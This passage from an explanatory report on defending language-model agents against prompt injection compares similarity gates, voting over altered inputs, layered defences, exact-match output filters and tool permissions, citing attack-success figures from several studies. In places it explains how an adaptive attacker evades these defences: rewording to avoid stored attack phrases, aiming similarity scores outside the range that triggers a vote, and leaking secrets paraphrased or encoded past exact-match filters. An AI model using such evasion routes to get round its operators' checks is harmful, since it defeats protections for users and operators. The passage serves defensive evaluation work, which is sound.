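A tester can check a search by running it first on the undefended model and then on weakened versions of the defence. For a gate, the tester could start with a lenient threshold and tighten it in steps. For a vote, the defence could start by changing 1% of the characters and work up to 10%. If the search succeeds at the weaker settings and its success rate then falls steadily, a failure at the full setting is probably due to the defence. If the search fails in every test, even on the undefended model, the results show only that the attack is weak.

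### Using both together

The two kinds of defence cover some of each other's weaknesses. An operator could run the gate first, because it takes little compute, and run the vote only on inputs the gate lets through. The gate would usually catch a stored attack in plain prose, and the vote's alterations would usually break a string of odd characters that the gate missed.

Using both defences helps less against an adaptive attacker if the same wordings tend to pass both. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 wordings, of which 100 pass the gate and 200 reliably win the vote. If the two properties are unrelated, about 20 wordings will do both. If the gate mainly lets through plain, fluent requests, and those also survive alteration, as many as 100 could do both. The second case seems more likely for injections, because removing the stock phrases of known attacks makes a request less similar to the stored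 examples without making it more likely to fail when altered.

The operator could save money by voting only on messages with borderline similarity scores. If 5% of messages are borderline and each needs ten answers, the average is 1.45 answers per message instead of ten. But a white-box attacker who knows the borderline range can aim for a score outside it and avoid the vote.

Some evidence suggests that combining defences helps, but none of it comes from combining a gate with a vote. GuardrailAgent's second check caught most of the reworded jailbreaks that had passed its similarity lookup. Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers of defence: screening the user's message, labelling each piece of text by its source, and auditing the answer. Across three models, 71.4% of attacks succeeded with no defence, between 38.6% and 51.8% with a single layer, and 11.3% with all three. If each layer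 had removed the same proportion of attacks regardless of the others, about 17% would have succeeded, so the layers complemented one another.

Those attacks were static, and the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Of the 32 that still succeeded, 12 used new phrasing that the first layer didn't recognise, and an adaptive attacker would look for more of these. The full system wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless queries, fewer than the 5.1% that the first layer blocked on its own. This is hard to explain, because a later layer can't restore a message that an earlier one has blocked.

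*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested five defences against an adaptive attacker, including an input filter, warnings in the system prompt and markers around the user's text. Each defence eventually leaked most or all of the protected information when used alone. When the five were combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted a fragment of the system prompt or the assistant's name, and none obtained a secret. An attacker who has to satisfy several conditions at once apparently needs a much longer search, even when each condition is weak.

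### Checks that do not depend on wording

An output filter written in ordinary code compares each answer with the protected text, so the attack's wording doesn't affect it. The same study, from April 2026, found no leaks in 15,000 attacks with such a filter in place. But the filter and the test's scoring both looked for exact matches, so both would have missed a secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Such a filter also protects only text the operator can list in advance, and it doesn't stop an agent from sending an email or making a payment.

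Tool permissions limit which actions an agent can take. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against fixed rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) found that Progent cut average attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%, but the study tried only one template on one weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and no optimised white-box attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses no injected text in its test and inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the injection had already succeeded. Its permission layer still let 18 of 609 attacks through. Permissions can also be too broad for the task. A rule that lets an assistant pay any invoice would allow the plumber's altered one, whereas a rule that allows payments only to approved accounts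 would block it, if someone had checked those accounts beforehand.
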